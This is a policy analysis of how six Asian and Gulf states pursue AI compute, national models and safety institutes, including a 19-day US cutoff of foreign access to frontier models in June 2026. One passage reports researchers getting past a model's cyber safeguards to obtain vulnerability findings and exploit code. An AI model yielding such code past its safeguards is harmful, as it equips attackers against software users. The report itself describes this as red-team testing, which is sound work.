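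In October 2025, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Korea, Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. Up to 50,000 were to go to the government, about 50,000 each to Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and about 60,000 to the internet company Naver. These were planned purchases spread over several years. Korea's good access to chips probably owes more to its alliance with the United States than to its memory industry, since Nvidia also signed large agreements that year with Gulf buyers that make no memory chips.

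The government had more trouble with its national AI computing centre. It offered the project to private companies twice in 2025, and no one bid. Companies objected to terms that gave the state a majority stake and could require them to buy out that stake later. After officials relaxed these terms, a group led by Samsung SDS took on the project in Haenam, in the south-west, and planned to install 15,000 advanced chips by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030. Some of these may be the same chips as in the Nvidia agreement, so adding the totals could double-count them.

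On 2 December 2026 South Korea's parliament passed the budget for 2027. 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*, reports that the science ministry will receive 29.7 trillion won and spend about 9.4 trillion of it, or roughly $6 billion, on AI. The AI spending covers Korean models and help for industry as well as computing. It is more than four times what the government promised in 2018 for five years of AI research, although the two sums do not cover exactly the same things. It is also less than 1 per cent of what five American companies expected to invest in 2026.

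Private companies are building too. On 28 November President Lee Jae-myung attended the groundbreaking for the GS group's AI data centre in Donghae, on the east coast, and promised to mobilise the whole government behind AI.

### The UAE: a campus in a war zone

In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. G42, the Emirati AI company in charge of the campus, is among the business interests of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

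In return for access to chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The US granted permission in stages. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company, to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions.

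In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered. In April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of the site near Al Dhafra Air Base.

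Reuters' sources said in September that Emirati officials were likely to spread the rest of the 5 gigawatts across the country instead of building it all on one campus. They were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 replied that work was going ahead as planned. Spreading the sites out makes each one a less valuable target, but they then need fast links between them, and training one very large model across several sites is harder than training it in one place.

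The first phase has kept roughly to its schedule. On 8 December 2026 Khazna, G42's data centre company, announced that it had finished two buildings meant for the first 200 megawatts. It was starting to test and commission them, so they were not yet in full service (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) adds that Khazna was due to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

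At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The UAE's cheap gas, solar and nuclear power is one reason American companies wanted to build there, but 4 of the planned 5 gigawatts do not yet have a confirmed site.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar: large plans, small beginnings

The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, set up HUMAIN in May 2025, and the kingdom's projects run through it. The company announces projects often, so it helps to sort them by how far along they are.

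| Stage by late 2026 | Project | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Running | AMD chips, with AMD and Cisco | First systems, with up to 250 MW more from 2027 |
| Installation due to begin | More Nvidia chips | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 chips |
| Under construction | First part of the Oxagon campus on the Red Sea | 100 MW of a planned 1,500 MW |
| Out to tender | Al-Saad data centre, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option to reach 200 MW |
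| Infrastructure contractor chosen | Another HUMAIN campus | 6,000 MW |

Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the running systems, and EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes the chip order. The trade magazine MEED covered the construction in *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) and *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). Of the 7,500 megawatts planned for the two campuses, HUMAIN had started building 100.

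HUMAIN signed two loans on 8 November. One, of up to $293 million, pays for chips that use about 25 megawatts. The other, of up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines that could serve 1,000 megawatts. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a commentary by Nexithon Technologies, interprets this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. A simpler reason to borrow in this order is that substations take years to build and last for decades, while chips lose value every year, so it makes sense to buy chips last.

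Qatar started later. In December 2025 a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund announced a $20 billion joint venture in AI infrastructure with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Like the UAE and Saudi Arabia, Qatar will need American licences for advanced chips.

### Malaysia: other people's data centres

Malaysia has attracted far more data centres than its 2021 roadmap would suggest. Most are in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2021, and within three years companies had built, begun or committed to more than 1,000 megawatts. Land and power were cheaper there than in Singapore, and the cables to Singapore were short.

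Foreign companies own most of this capacity. The American investor Blackstone controls AirTrunk, an Australian company that is one of the big operators in Johor. Microsoft, Google and Oracle have announced large investments in Malaysia. YTL, a Malaysian power and property group, is an exception, with a data centre in Johor that uses Nvidia chips.

Chinese companies have been important customers of data centres in Malaysia and Thailand, where they train AI models on chips they cannot import. The new American controls directly affect this business. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expects them to reduce demand for South-East Asia's existing and new data centres, and thinks Malaysia is likely to suffer most. 박 (2026) reports his view in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, and adds that the Malaysian government said on 12 November that it was considering a law to supervise data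 centres and the use of advanced chips.

The government had already acted against smuggling in July 2025, when it began requiring companies to obtain a permit and give 30 days' notice before exporting American AI chips from Malaysia or moving them through the country. The permits can stop shipments to China, but they don't affect chips that stay in Johor while customers in China use them over the internet.

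Malaysia has also found it hard to turn to suppliers outside the United States. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 servers with AI chips from China's Huawei, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The US government had just warned that using Huawei's AI chips could breach American export rules. Whatever the reason for the withdrawal, Malaysia relies on American companies for most of its data centre investment, so building a national system on Chinese chips would be a considerable risk.

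### Singapore: little room at home

Singapore has money, engineers and good internet cables but very little land, and it generates almost all its electricity from imported gas. Data centres used about 7 per cent of its power in 2020. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022, but in 2023 it allocated only 80 megawatts among four bidders. In 2024 it announced at least 300 megawatts more, for data centres of all kinds.

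The state's own supercomputers are for research. The national centre met the first strategy's supercomputing target by 2024 with a system built around about 320 H100 chips, but by then leading American developers were training models on tens of thousands of such chips. The government has since promised S$270 million for the next generation of supercomputers.

Singaporean companies have responded by building abroad. Singtel, the national telecoms group, is developing data centres in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, and other Singapore-based operators are doing the same. This eases the land shortage, but it puts some of the capacity Singapore relies on under another government's laws. That capacity also needs another set of American licences, since Malaysia and Indonesia are on the same list.

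In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia and may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. In November 2026 Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked for records about a chip-diversion investigation involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Such cases help explain why the United States put Singapore, a close security partner, on a list of diversion risks.

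Singapore's officials seem to accept that the country cannot compete on scale. 김 reports that the head of its Economic Development Board's Seoul office told a Korean audience in November 2026 that Singapore "is not a suitable environment" for developing frontier models. He presented the country as a place where foreign AI companies can test and sell products. *Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment* (Yu, 2026) describes a similar policy, which includes "resilient access to compute", a phrase that does not mention ownership.

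### Measured against one American campus

The Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, which Oracle operates for OpenAI, is a useful comparison for these figures because its developers published both its power and its chip count. They designed it for about 1,200 megawatts and some 400,000 Blackwell chips, or 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. HUMAIN's latest Nvidia order has almost the same ratio, with 84 megawatts for 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts each. Chip orders can therefore be converted into megawatts at roughly 3 kilowatts per chip.

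| Capacity | Megawatts | Share of Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, as designed | 1,200 | 100% |
| South Korea, all buyers in the Nvidia agreement (260,000 chips) | 780 | 65% |
| UAE, first two buildings | 200 | 17% |
| South Korea, government's share (50,000 chips) | 150 | 13% |
| Saudi Arabia, first part of Oxagon | 100 | 8% |
| Saudi Arabia, latest Nvidia order | 84 | 7% |
| One country's allocation under the diffusion rule (20,000 Blackwell chips) | 60 | 5% |

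The conversion between chips and power is rough, since older chips use less power and buildings differ. The Korean total also makes Korea look stronger than it is, because five buyers will install the chips in many places over several years, so no one will be able to train a single model on all of them. In Abilene, one developer can use most of the site. Johor's data centres may together draw as much power as Abilene, but much of that goes to ordinary cloud computing for many customers.

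Abilene is no longer exceptional either. Meta is building a campus in Louisiana that it plans to expand to as much as 5 gigawatts. If the UAE finishes all 5 of its planned gigawatts, its site, or network of sites, will be comparable in size, with room for more than 1.6 million chips. That is over 80 times the standard allocation the Biden administration had offered four months before the US and UAE governments announced the project.

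### Hosting compute and controlling it

Megawatts measure how much computing happens in a country but not who decides what it is used for. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates activities that take place on a country's territory from those of companies headquartered there, and warns that neither proves government control. Swiss companies, for instance, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has four activities on its territory but only one through its own companies.

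For a data centre, control depends on who owns the chips, who has the right to use them, and who can stop the supply of new chips, repairs and software. In the UAE, G42 is building the campus, but American companies are to run much of it, and OpenAI will be a major user. In Saudi Arabia, 50 of the 84 megawatts in HUMAIN's Nvidia order are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The first customer for HUMAIN's campus at Neom, the new development region on the Red Sea, is Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

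A country that hosts computing equipment earns rent and taxes, its engineers gain experience, and local users may get faster service. Its courts and regulators can also reach the equipment, which they could not do if it were in Texas. A host can negotiate for a reserved share of the capacity, and the UAE's agreement reportedly gives it a generous one. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, claims the first gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's best models.

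But the host carries risks it does not control. A government could in theory seize the machines in an emergency. It would then lose the software updates, spare parts and future chips that keep them useful, so it could probably do this only once. The United States also decides which customers the host may serve, as Malaysia has just learned. And the UAE's experience in March shows that an American-branded data centre can become a military target because of a dispute that does not involve the host.

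South Korea has the strongest position of the six states, although it hosts no data-centre campus as large as the UAE's. Korean companies and the Korean state will own most of the chips they have ordered and need no American licence to import them. Korea and its memory-chip customers would also both suffer if that trade stopped. Singapore and Malaysia control little of the large computing capacity they host. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN and the UAE's G42 own more of what they build than most Malaysian operators do, but they need American permission for every chip shipment.

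### Were data and talent the scarce inputs?

Compute limits the building of frontier models more than data or engineers do. American officials have rationed chips but never tried to ration data. The UAE gave up its AI ties with China and invested in American data centres in exchange for chips, and none of the six governments has made a comparable concession for data or engineers. General models have also weakened the case for collecting a separate national dataset for each use.

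High spending on compute is weaker evidence of foresight, since governments may buy chips because their rivals do or because Nvidia markets them effectively. Top researchers also remained scarce. The leading American companies pay their best researchers more than most governments pay whole laboratories, and a middle power with 50,000 chips still needs people who know how to train a model on them.

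The old assumption held up better for using AI, which most of the strategies were about. A hospital or bank can use a foreign model over the internet without owning advanced chips, and the diffusion rule would not have restricted that. Malaysia's civil service is still short of AI specialists and compatible data systems. Singapore's officials expected in 2019 that changing organisations would be harder than obtaining technology, and little has contradicted that view.

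Policies have not fully caught up with the change. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents, most of them national, and found that about a third of all references to elements of the AI supply chain concerned only four of the 137 elements. Two of the four were data governance and specialised or national datasets. About a third of the elements, ranging from materials to networking equipment, were never mentioned.

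None of the six first strategies listed electricity as a shortage, but it may be the next one to matter. Singapore has rationed power for data centres since 2019. Johor's authorities turned down nearly a third of data centre applications over several months in 2024, partly to protect power and water supplies. The Gulf states have more energy to spare than either, but HUMAIN is borrowing more for power lines than for chips.

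## Access to the strongest models and the case for national ones

In June 2026 the American government cut off all foreigners' access to two of the best AI models for 19 days. The first AI strategies had mostly assumed that anyone could buy the best foreign systems. The cutoff did little direct damage, but it strengthened the argument for sovereign models.

### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic had set up Glasswing in April so that vetted organisations could find and fix software weaknesses before attackers found them.

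| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic admits about 150 more organisations from 15 countries to Glasswing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners |
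| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 9 July | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to the public |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

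The government acted after Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards. They persuaded the model to identify weaknesses in some software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese model.

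Officials also distrusted some of the foreign users. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* cites a Washington Post account in which Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 organisations to approve, then added 50 more without promptly telling it. While checking the additions, the White House found a Korean telecoms company it suspected of links with China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* cites a WIRED report that the company was SK Telecom and that the White House had ordered its access revoked days before the general ban. Korea's three large operators denied any involvement. In January 2025 the US had put South Korea in the most favoured group for access to chips, but this did not protect its access to models.

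OpenAI's case was less formal. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the release at the government's request, and it objects to such a process becoming "the long-term default". Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI opened the model to the public only after the administration approved. A request affects a bank in Riyadh the same way an order would, but it leaves no published rule that a foreign government could study or contest.

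Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after it went on sale, so few foreign firms can have come to depend on it, and the company's older models stayed available. A similar order against models that hospitals had used for a year would do far more harm. The June order hurt foreign cyber defenders most. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order shut out defenders in partner countries, for whom Anthropic had designed Glasswing.

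### How the six governments responded

South Korea had the most at stake. Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and the state's internet security agency had joined Glasswing ten days before the order. They had received their credentials but had not begun to use the model in earnest, according to *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership in jeopardy* (Shin, 2026). The National Security Office led the government's response, which suggests Seoul saw the matter as more than a commercial dispute. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, said such cut-offs could happen again at any time and countries needed their own capabilities to fall back on.

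Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum* predicted that the government would speed up its national model project. Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) also urged it to use Korea's place in the chip supply chain as leverage. Meanwhile, by 18 June the government had a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, which had just cut off its access and was opening an office in Seoul. The agreement is compatible with the national project, since a national model takes years to build and Korean firms need foreign ones in the meantime.

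Singaporean member of parliament Kenneth Tiong asked whether the country needed continued access to frontier AI, how the government would secure it, and how far behind the frontier Singapore could acceptably be. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied on 7 July that frontier models help with advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses are a small part of demand. It said good enough models were already available for most other work. The ministry expected export controls to continue to shape access and planned to keep partnerships with several providers. It did not answer Tiong's question about an acceptable lag.

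The reply is realistic about what a small state can demand, but a small share of demand can matter a lot if it includes the defence of banks and power stations. Using several providers also helps only if no single government can restrict them all. In June Washington restricted two American companies within two weeks, so a ministry with Anthropic as its main supplier and OpenAI as its reserve could have lost the newest models of both. *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, a commentary from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, warns of the same problem in banking and healthcare.

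The governments of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Malaysia appear to have issued no official response. The UAE had invested in the companies concerned. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX owned stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and had just joined Anthropic's $65 billion fundraising. The order came less than two weeks later and made no exception for shareholders' countries.

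Malaysia had already faced a similar problem over Chinese AI. In the week of the withdrawn Huawei announcement, its trade ministry also distanced itself from a private project to build a sovereign AI system on Chinese technology, US-ASEAN Business Council (2025) reports. Washington can cut off such a state's access to American models, and the state may also damage its relations with Washington by choosing Chinese ones.

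### Carnegie's four worlds

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) treat the June cut-off as a warning and ask which strategies make sense when nobody knows how AI will develop. Their answer depends on how fast the best models improve and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

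| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| **Slow progress** | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

Winter-Levy defines Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap. In this scenario, one company or a small group develops systems that others cannot copy. Large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, and the leading laboratories learn to block distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States can then restrict access to the best models, and their military value gives it a motive to do so. The places given here for the other three scenarios are inferred from their names.

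The other worlds pose different problems. If progress is fast but cheap models keep up, no supplier can force terms on a country by threatening to cut off access, but economies that reorganise slowly will quickly fall behind. If the best models are far ahead of cheap ones and progress is slow, governments have time to negotiate over who gets which models. If cheap models are almost as good as the best and progress is slow, whoever uses them well has the advantage.

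Winter-Levy concedes that the two variables are not fully independent, since heavy spending on compute could both speed up progress and widen the gap. The four worlds are therefore not equally likely. Still, they account for differences in how fast AI improves, which MIGHT's scenarios in Malaysia omit because they vary who owns and regulates AI instead.

South Korea is the best placed of the four for Chokepoint World, because American chip designers need its memory chips. The Gulf states fit Tiered Access better. They can offer money, energy and land in return for a place on a high tier, as the UAE has already done for chips, but the United States could find those things elsewhere. Singapore has prepared most for the two worlds with a small gap, where it could choose among good models and spread them through the economy. Malaysia also fits those worlds, although its ministries would have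 to adapt much faster if progress were fast. In a world with a large gap, it would have little to trade.

The present looks like a mixture of these scenarios. Progress is fast, and the gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the task. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A ministry can therefore be in Transform or Die when it processes tax returns and closer to Chokepoint World when it defends its network, so it needs to measure the gap for each important use.

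Winter-Levy judges that leverage over part of the supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. This is good advice for South Korea, which already has such leverage. It is less useful to Singapore and Malaysia, because chokepoints are few and take decades to create, as Taiwan's did. The most robust policy for Singapore and Malaysia is to use AI widely through suppliers they can replace. This benefits them in both scenarios where the gap is small and has some value in the others.

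Building a national model to match the frontier is also a weak strategy whether the gap between open-weight models and the best ones is large or small. If the gap is large, the national model will probably be far behind too. If it is small, a state can download an open-weight model nearly as good as the best. Such a national model is clearly worthwhile only if foreign developers stop both selling their best models and publishing open-weight ones. That possibility needs its own scenario.

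### Pooling, trading and buying

States too small to build a frontier model alone could build one together. Brookings argues that middle powers can preserve meaningful choice if they act collectively. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment has estimated the cost for a group of allied democracies at roughly $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies expected to invest in 2026, so the G7 countries other than the United States could probably afford it.

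Besides finding the money, the partners would have to agree on where to put the data centres, who uses the model first and what happens when one of them elects a government that wants to leave. None of the six states discussed here belongs to the G7, so they could end up buying access to a middle-power model on terms that others had set. That would still be an improvement, because a seller that needs several governments' consent to cut off a customer is less likely to do it suddenly.

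The columnist Gideon Rachman is pessimistic about cooperation between middle powers in general. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), written after the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November, he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

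Forethought proposes that middle powers, including South Korea, help the United States compete with China in return for continued access to frontier AI, but admits that it is hard to see what they could do if the United States broke the deal. Malaysia and the Gulf states trade heavily with both sides, so the bargain would hurt their trade with China. Leicht argues for importing American systems in *Import Imperatives*, and elsewhere suggests that Europe combine its industrial data with American models. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that closer integration with American laboratories leads to further capture.

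Caffarra is writing about Europe, but SK Telecom's experience supports her point. The company had just joined an American security programme when it reportedly lost access over a suspicion it had no chance to answer publicly beforehand. Her objection is weaker for a state whose alternative is worse AI, because worse tools would put it at a disadvantage every day, while dependence harms it only when the supplier exploits it.

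Most governments and firms in South-East Asia need useful, affordable AI more than they need the best model, Zenobia Chan argues in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), published in The Straits Times. She lists four obstacles: price, political restrictions, poor performance in local languages and the cost of switching suppliers. She considers dependence a vulnerability when an organisation cannot replace a supplier quickly, affordably and without serious disruption.

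Officials can test how hard it is to switch from one company's model to another's. A hospital group could move its appointment system to a different model for a weekend, time the change and count the errors. Chan expects South-East Asian governments to combine American and Chinese technology. Several governments could also pool their testing at modest cost, for example by sharing tests of how well different models handle Malay or Tamil.

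### What the national models are

All four cases have national models of some kind. Their size is usually given in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Models with more parameters can generally do more, though training matters at least as much. Developers can train a model from scratch or, for far less money, adapt an existing open-weight one.

| State | Model | Parameters | Starting point |
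|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A.X K1, SK Telecom (2026) | 519 billion | Own training |
| South Korea | K-EXAONE, LG (2026) | 236 billion | Own training |
| South Korea | Solar Open, Upstage (2026) | 102 billion | Own training |
| Singapore | SEA-LION version 4 (2025) | 27 or 32 billion | Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen |
| UAE | Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | Own training |
| UAE | K2 Think (2025) | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen |
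| UAE | K2 Think V2 (2026) | 70 billion | Own training |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM 34B (2025) | 34 billion | Own training, by HUMAIN's account |
| Qatar | Fanar Prime (2024) | 9 billion | Google's Gemma |
| Malaysia | MaLLaM (2024) | Up to 5 billion | Own training |

Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model of 2025 that has no connection with the Emirati K2 family, has about a trillion parameters.

South Korea has the most ambitious programme. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to develop Korean models and set aside about 530 billion won ($390 million) in computing, data and other support. The models were meant to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the best foreign ones, the same percentage that the 2019 strategy had set for Korean AI technology in 2030. The ministry planned to reassess the teams about every six months and narrow them to two.

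The ministry also insisted that the models be developed independently. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, whose model read images with a component trained by Alibaba, and the games company NC. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and a start-up, Motif Technologies, joined later. Upstage had opened its training records to outside experts after a critic accused it of copying a Chinese model. Users would probably not mind who trained an image component, so the ministry was paying for the ability to build models as well as for the models themselves.

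LG's K-EXAONE scored 32 in early 2026 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. That made it one of the strongest open-weight models outside China, but the best American models scored about 50. By November the leading models had improved, and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026), a results page from Artificial Analysis, lists a score of 65 for Anthropic's newer model. The company revises its index, so this score may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

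Singapore spent much less. In December 2023 the government announced S$70 million for a two-year programme to develop language models for South-East Asia. AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, with up to 7 billion parameters. It later switched to adapting models from Meta, Google and Alibaba with text in regional languages. The Alibaba-based version can run on a good laptop. AI Singapore reported that this version led open models of similar and much larger size on SEA-HELM, a test of South-East Asian languages that AI Singapore helped to design. Ngiow, Mah and Kang, consultants who advise companies in Singapore, call the country's approach collaborative rather than exclusively sovereign.

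In the UAE, the Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. When the institute released it in September 2023, it was among the best open models, performing roughly between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The institute has since concentrated on much smaller models that run on modest hardware. Abu Dhabi's AI university sought to compete with leading models through K2 Think, which it built on a Chinese model. Its developers said K2 Think could match far bigger models at mathematics, but researchers at ETH Zurich objected that part of one test overlapped with the training data. For the second version, the university replaced the Chinese model with its own.

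In Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN uses ALLaM in an Arabic chat service. Malaysia's models come from private companies. The start-up Mesolitica trained MaLLaM, and YTL launched ILMU in August 2025, reporting that it beat GPT-4o, by then more than a year old, on Malaysian school examination questions.

None of these models is near the frontier in general ability. *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* (김, 2026) reports that the Boston Consulting Group still placed both South Korea and Singapore among its seven leading AI countries in October 2026, based on 33 measures that included readiness to use AI. Singapore achieved its ranking with adapted models.

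### Whether a national model is worth its cost

The events of June strengthened the case for national models mainly on grounds of continuity of access. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes the order as the first effective use of an American "kill switch" over AI. Nobody abroad can switch off a model that runs on a ministry's own computers, whether it is a national model or a Chinese or American open-weight model that the ministry has downloaded. The downloaded model is usually better. In June, Axios put the best Chinese open-weight models on a par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Anthropic offered when Fable 5 refused a request. Fortune (2026) notes that such models were already popular in developing countries because of their price.

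Open-weight models also have weaknesses. A developer cannot recall a downloaded copy, but it can stop releasing new models, and old copies fall behind as newer models improve. Lee Jinwon, the chief technology officer of the Korean chip company HyperAccel, told Asia Business Daily that some Chinese models were already closed to foreign users. Chinese models can also have political censorship built in. An intelligence agency may reasonably refuse to use one for some tasks, even on its own machines, because testers cannot rule out behaviour deliberately trained into it. Kim Seungjoo, a security professor at Korea University, wants sovereign AI for national security in particular, a much narrower project than building a rival to ChatGPT.

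The language argument for national models has lost some force. General models now handle Korean, Arabic and Malay well enough that millions of Koreans use ChatGPT although Korean alternatives exist. These models still need extra work to handle smaller languages such as Khmer and Lao, as well as local law and school curricula. SEA-LION shows that a state can do this by paying to adapt another developer's model. Its engineers depend on that developer's licence and inherit the model's faults, but they can switch to another base model and have done so several times.

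A national model can also improve a state's bargaining position. A government with a tolerable fallback can refuse a bad price or an intrusive condition, provided the other side believes the fallback is good enough to use. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* judges that the United States has only a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads. Open-weight models currently give every buyer a free fallback, so the Korean models add little. They would have added almost nothing in the dispute over Mythos, because Korean defenders wanted an ability that no Korean model had.

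These benefits have to be weighed against the cost. Korea's 530 billion won is small beside its AI budget of 9.4 trillion won for 2027, but Leicht's estimate for a joint frontier model is more than a thousand times that 530 billion. A state that spends at the Korean level can expect to stay behind, and has to renew its models every few months to keep the gap from widening. It also needs customers. Ko Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should develop fewer public chatbots itself and buy Korean companies' services, so that start-ups build a track record that helps them win other clients.

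The better reason to fund a national model is to keep people who know how to train one. If open-weight releases stopped, a country with such a team could keep improving the last good release instead of being left with an outdated model. Singapore has kept a team like this at a fraction of Korea's cost. Korea's higher spending has given it more practice in training large models from scratch, which would matter if it ever joined a coalition to build one.

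## Safety institutes and AI law

South Korea and Singapore each created a safety institute in 2024. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Malaysia appear to have no public body that tests frontier models. Only South Korea has a general AI law, which took effect in January 2026 and places extra duties on developers of the largest models. Foreign companies build nearly all of those models, so both the institutes and the law depend heavily on their cooperation.

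### South Korea: six evaluators

Korea's AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) opened in November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, as part of the state electronics institute ETRI. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would find ways to assess and reduce AI risks. He also promised to help Korean AI companies with risks that made them less competitive, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*. These aims usually fit together, but an institute meant to help Korean firms will find it harder to publish test results that damage one.

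Article 12 of South Korea's AI law gives the country's AI Safety Institute six tasks: analysing risks, studying policy, developing evaluation methods, researching technology and standards, cooperating with other countries, and helping to make the largest AI systems safe (Korea AISI, 2025). The list includes no power to demand access to a model or to stop its release.

South Korea's AI safety institute has six people carrying out technical evaluations, compared with 200 at the British institute and 34 at the American one, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). Its budget and computing equipment are also far behind those of the British, American and Japanese institutes.

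The government's draft budget for 2027 set aside 27.4 billion won, about $18 million, for AI safety and trust. That was 0.3 per cent of the science ministry's AI spending, according to 박 (2026), *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, which uses figures obtained by Lee Ju-hee, a member of parliament. The money also covers deepfakes and ethics reviews, so the institute can expect only part of it. Spending on models, computing and data was 224 times as large, up from 36 times in 2024. The draft included 3.85 trillion won for about 10,000 of Nvidia's next generation of chips (서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*), 140 times the safety budget.

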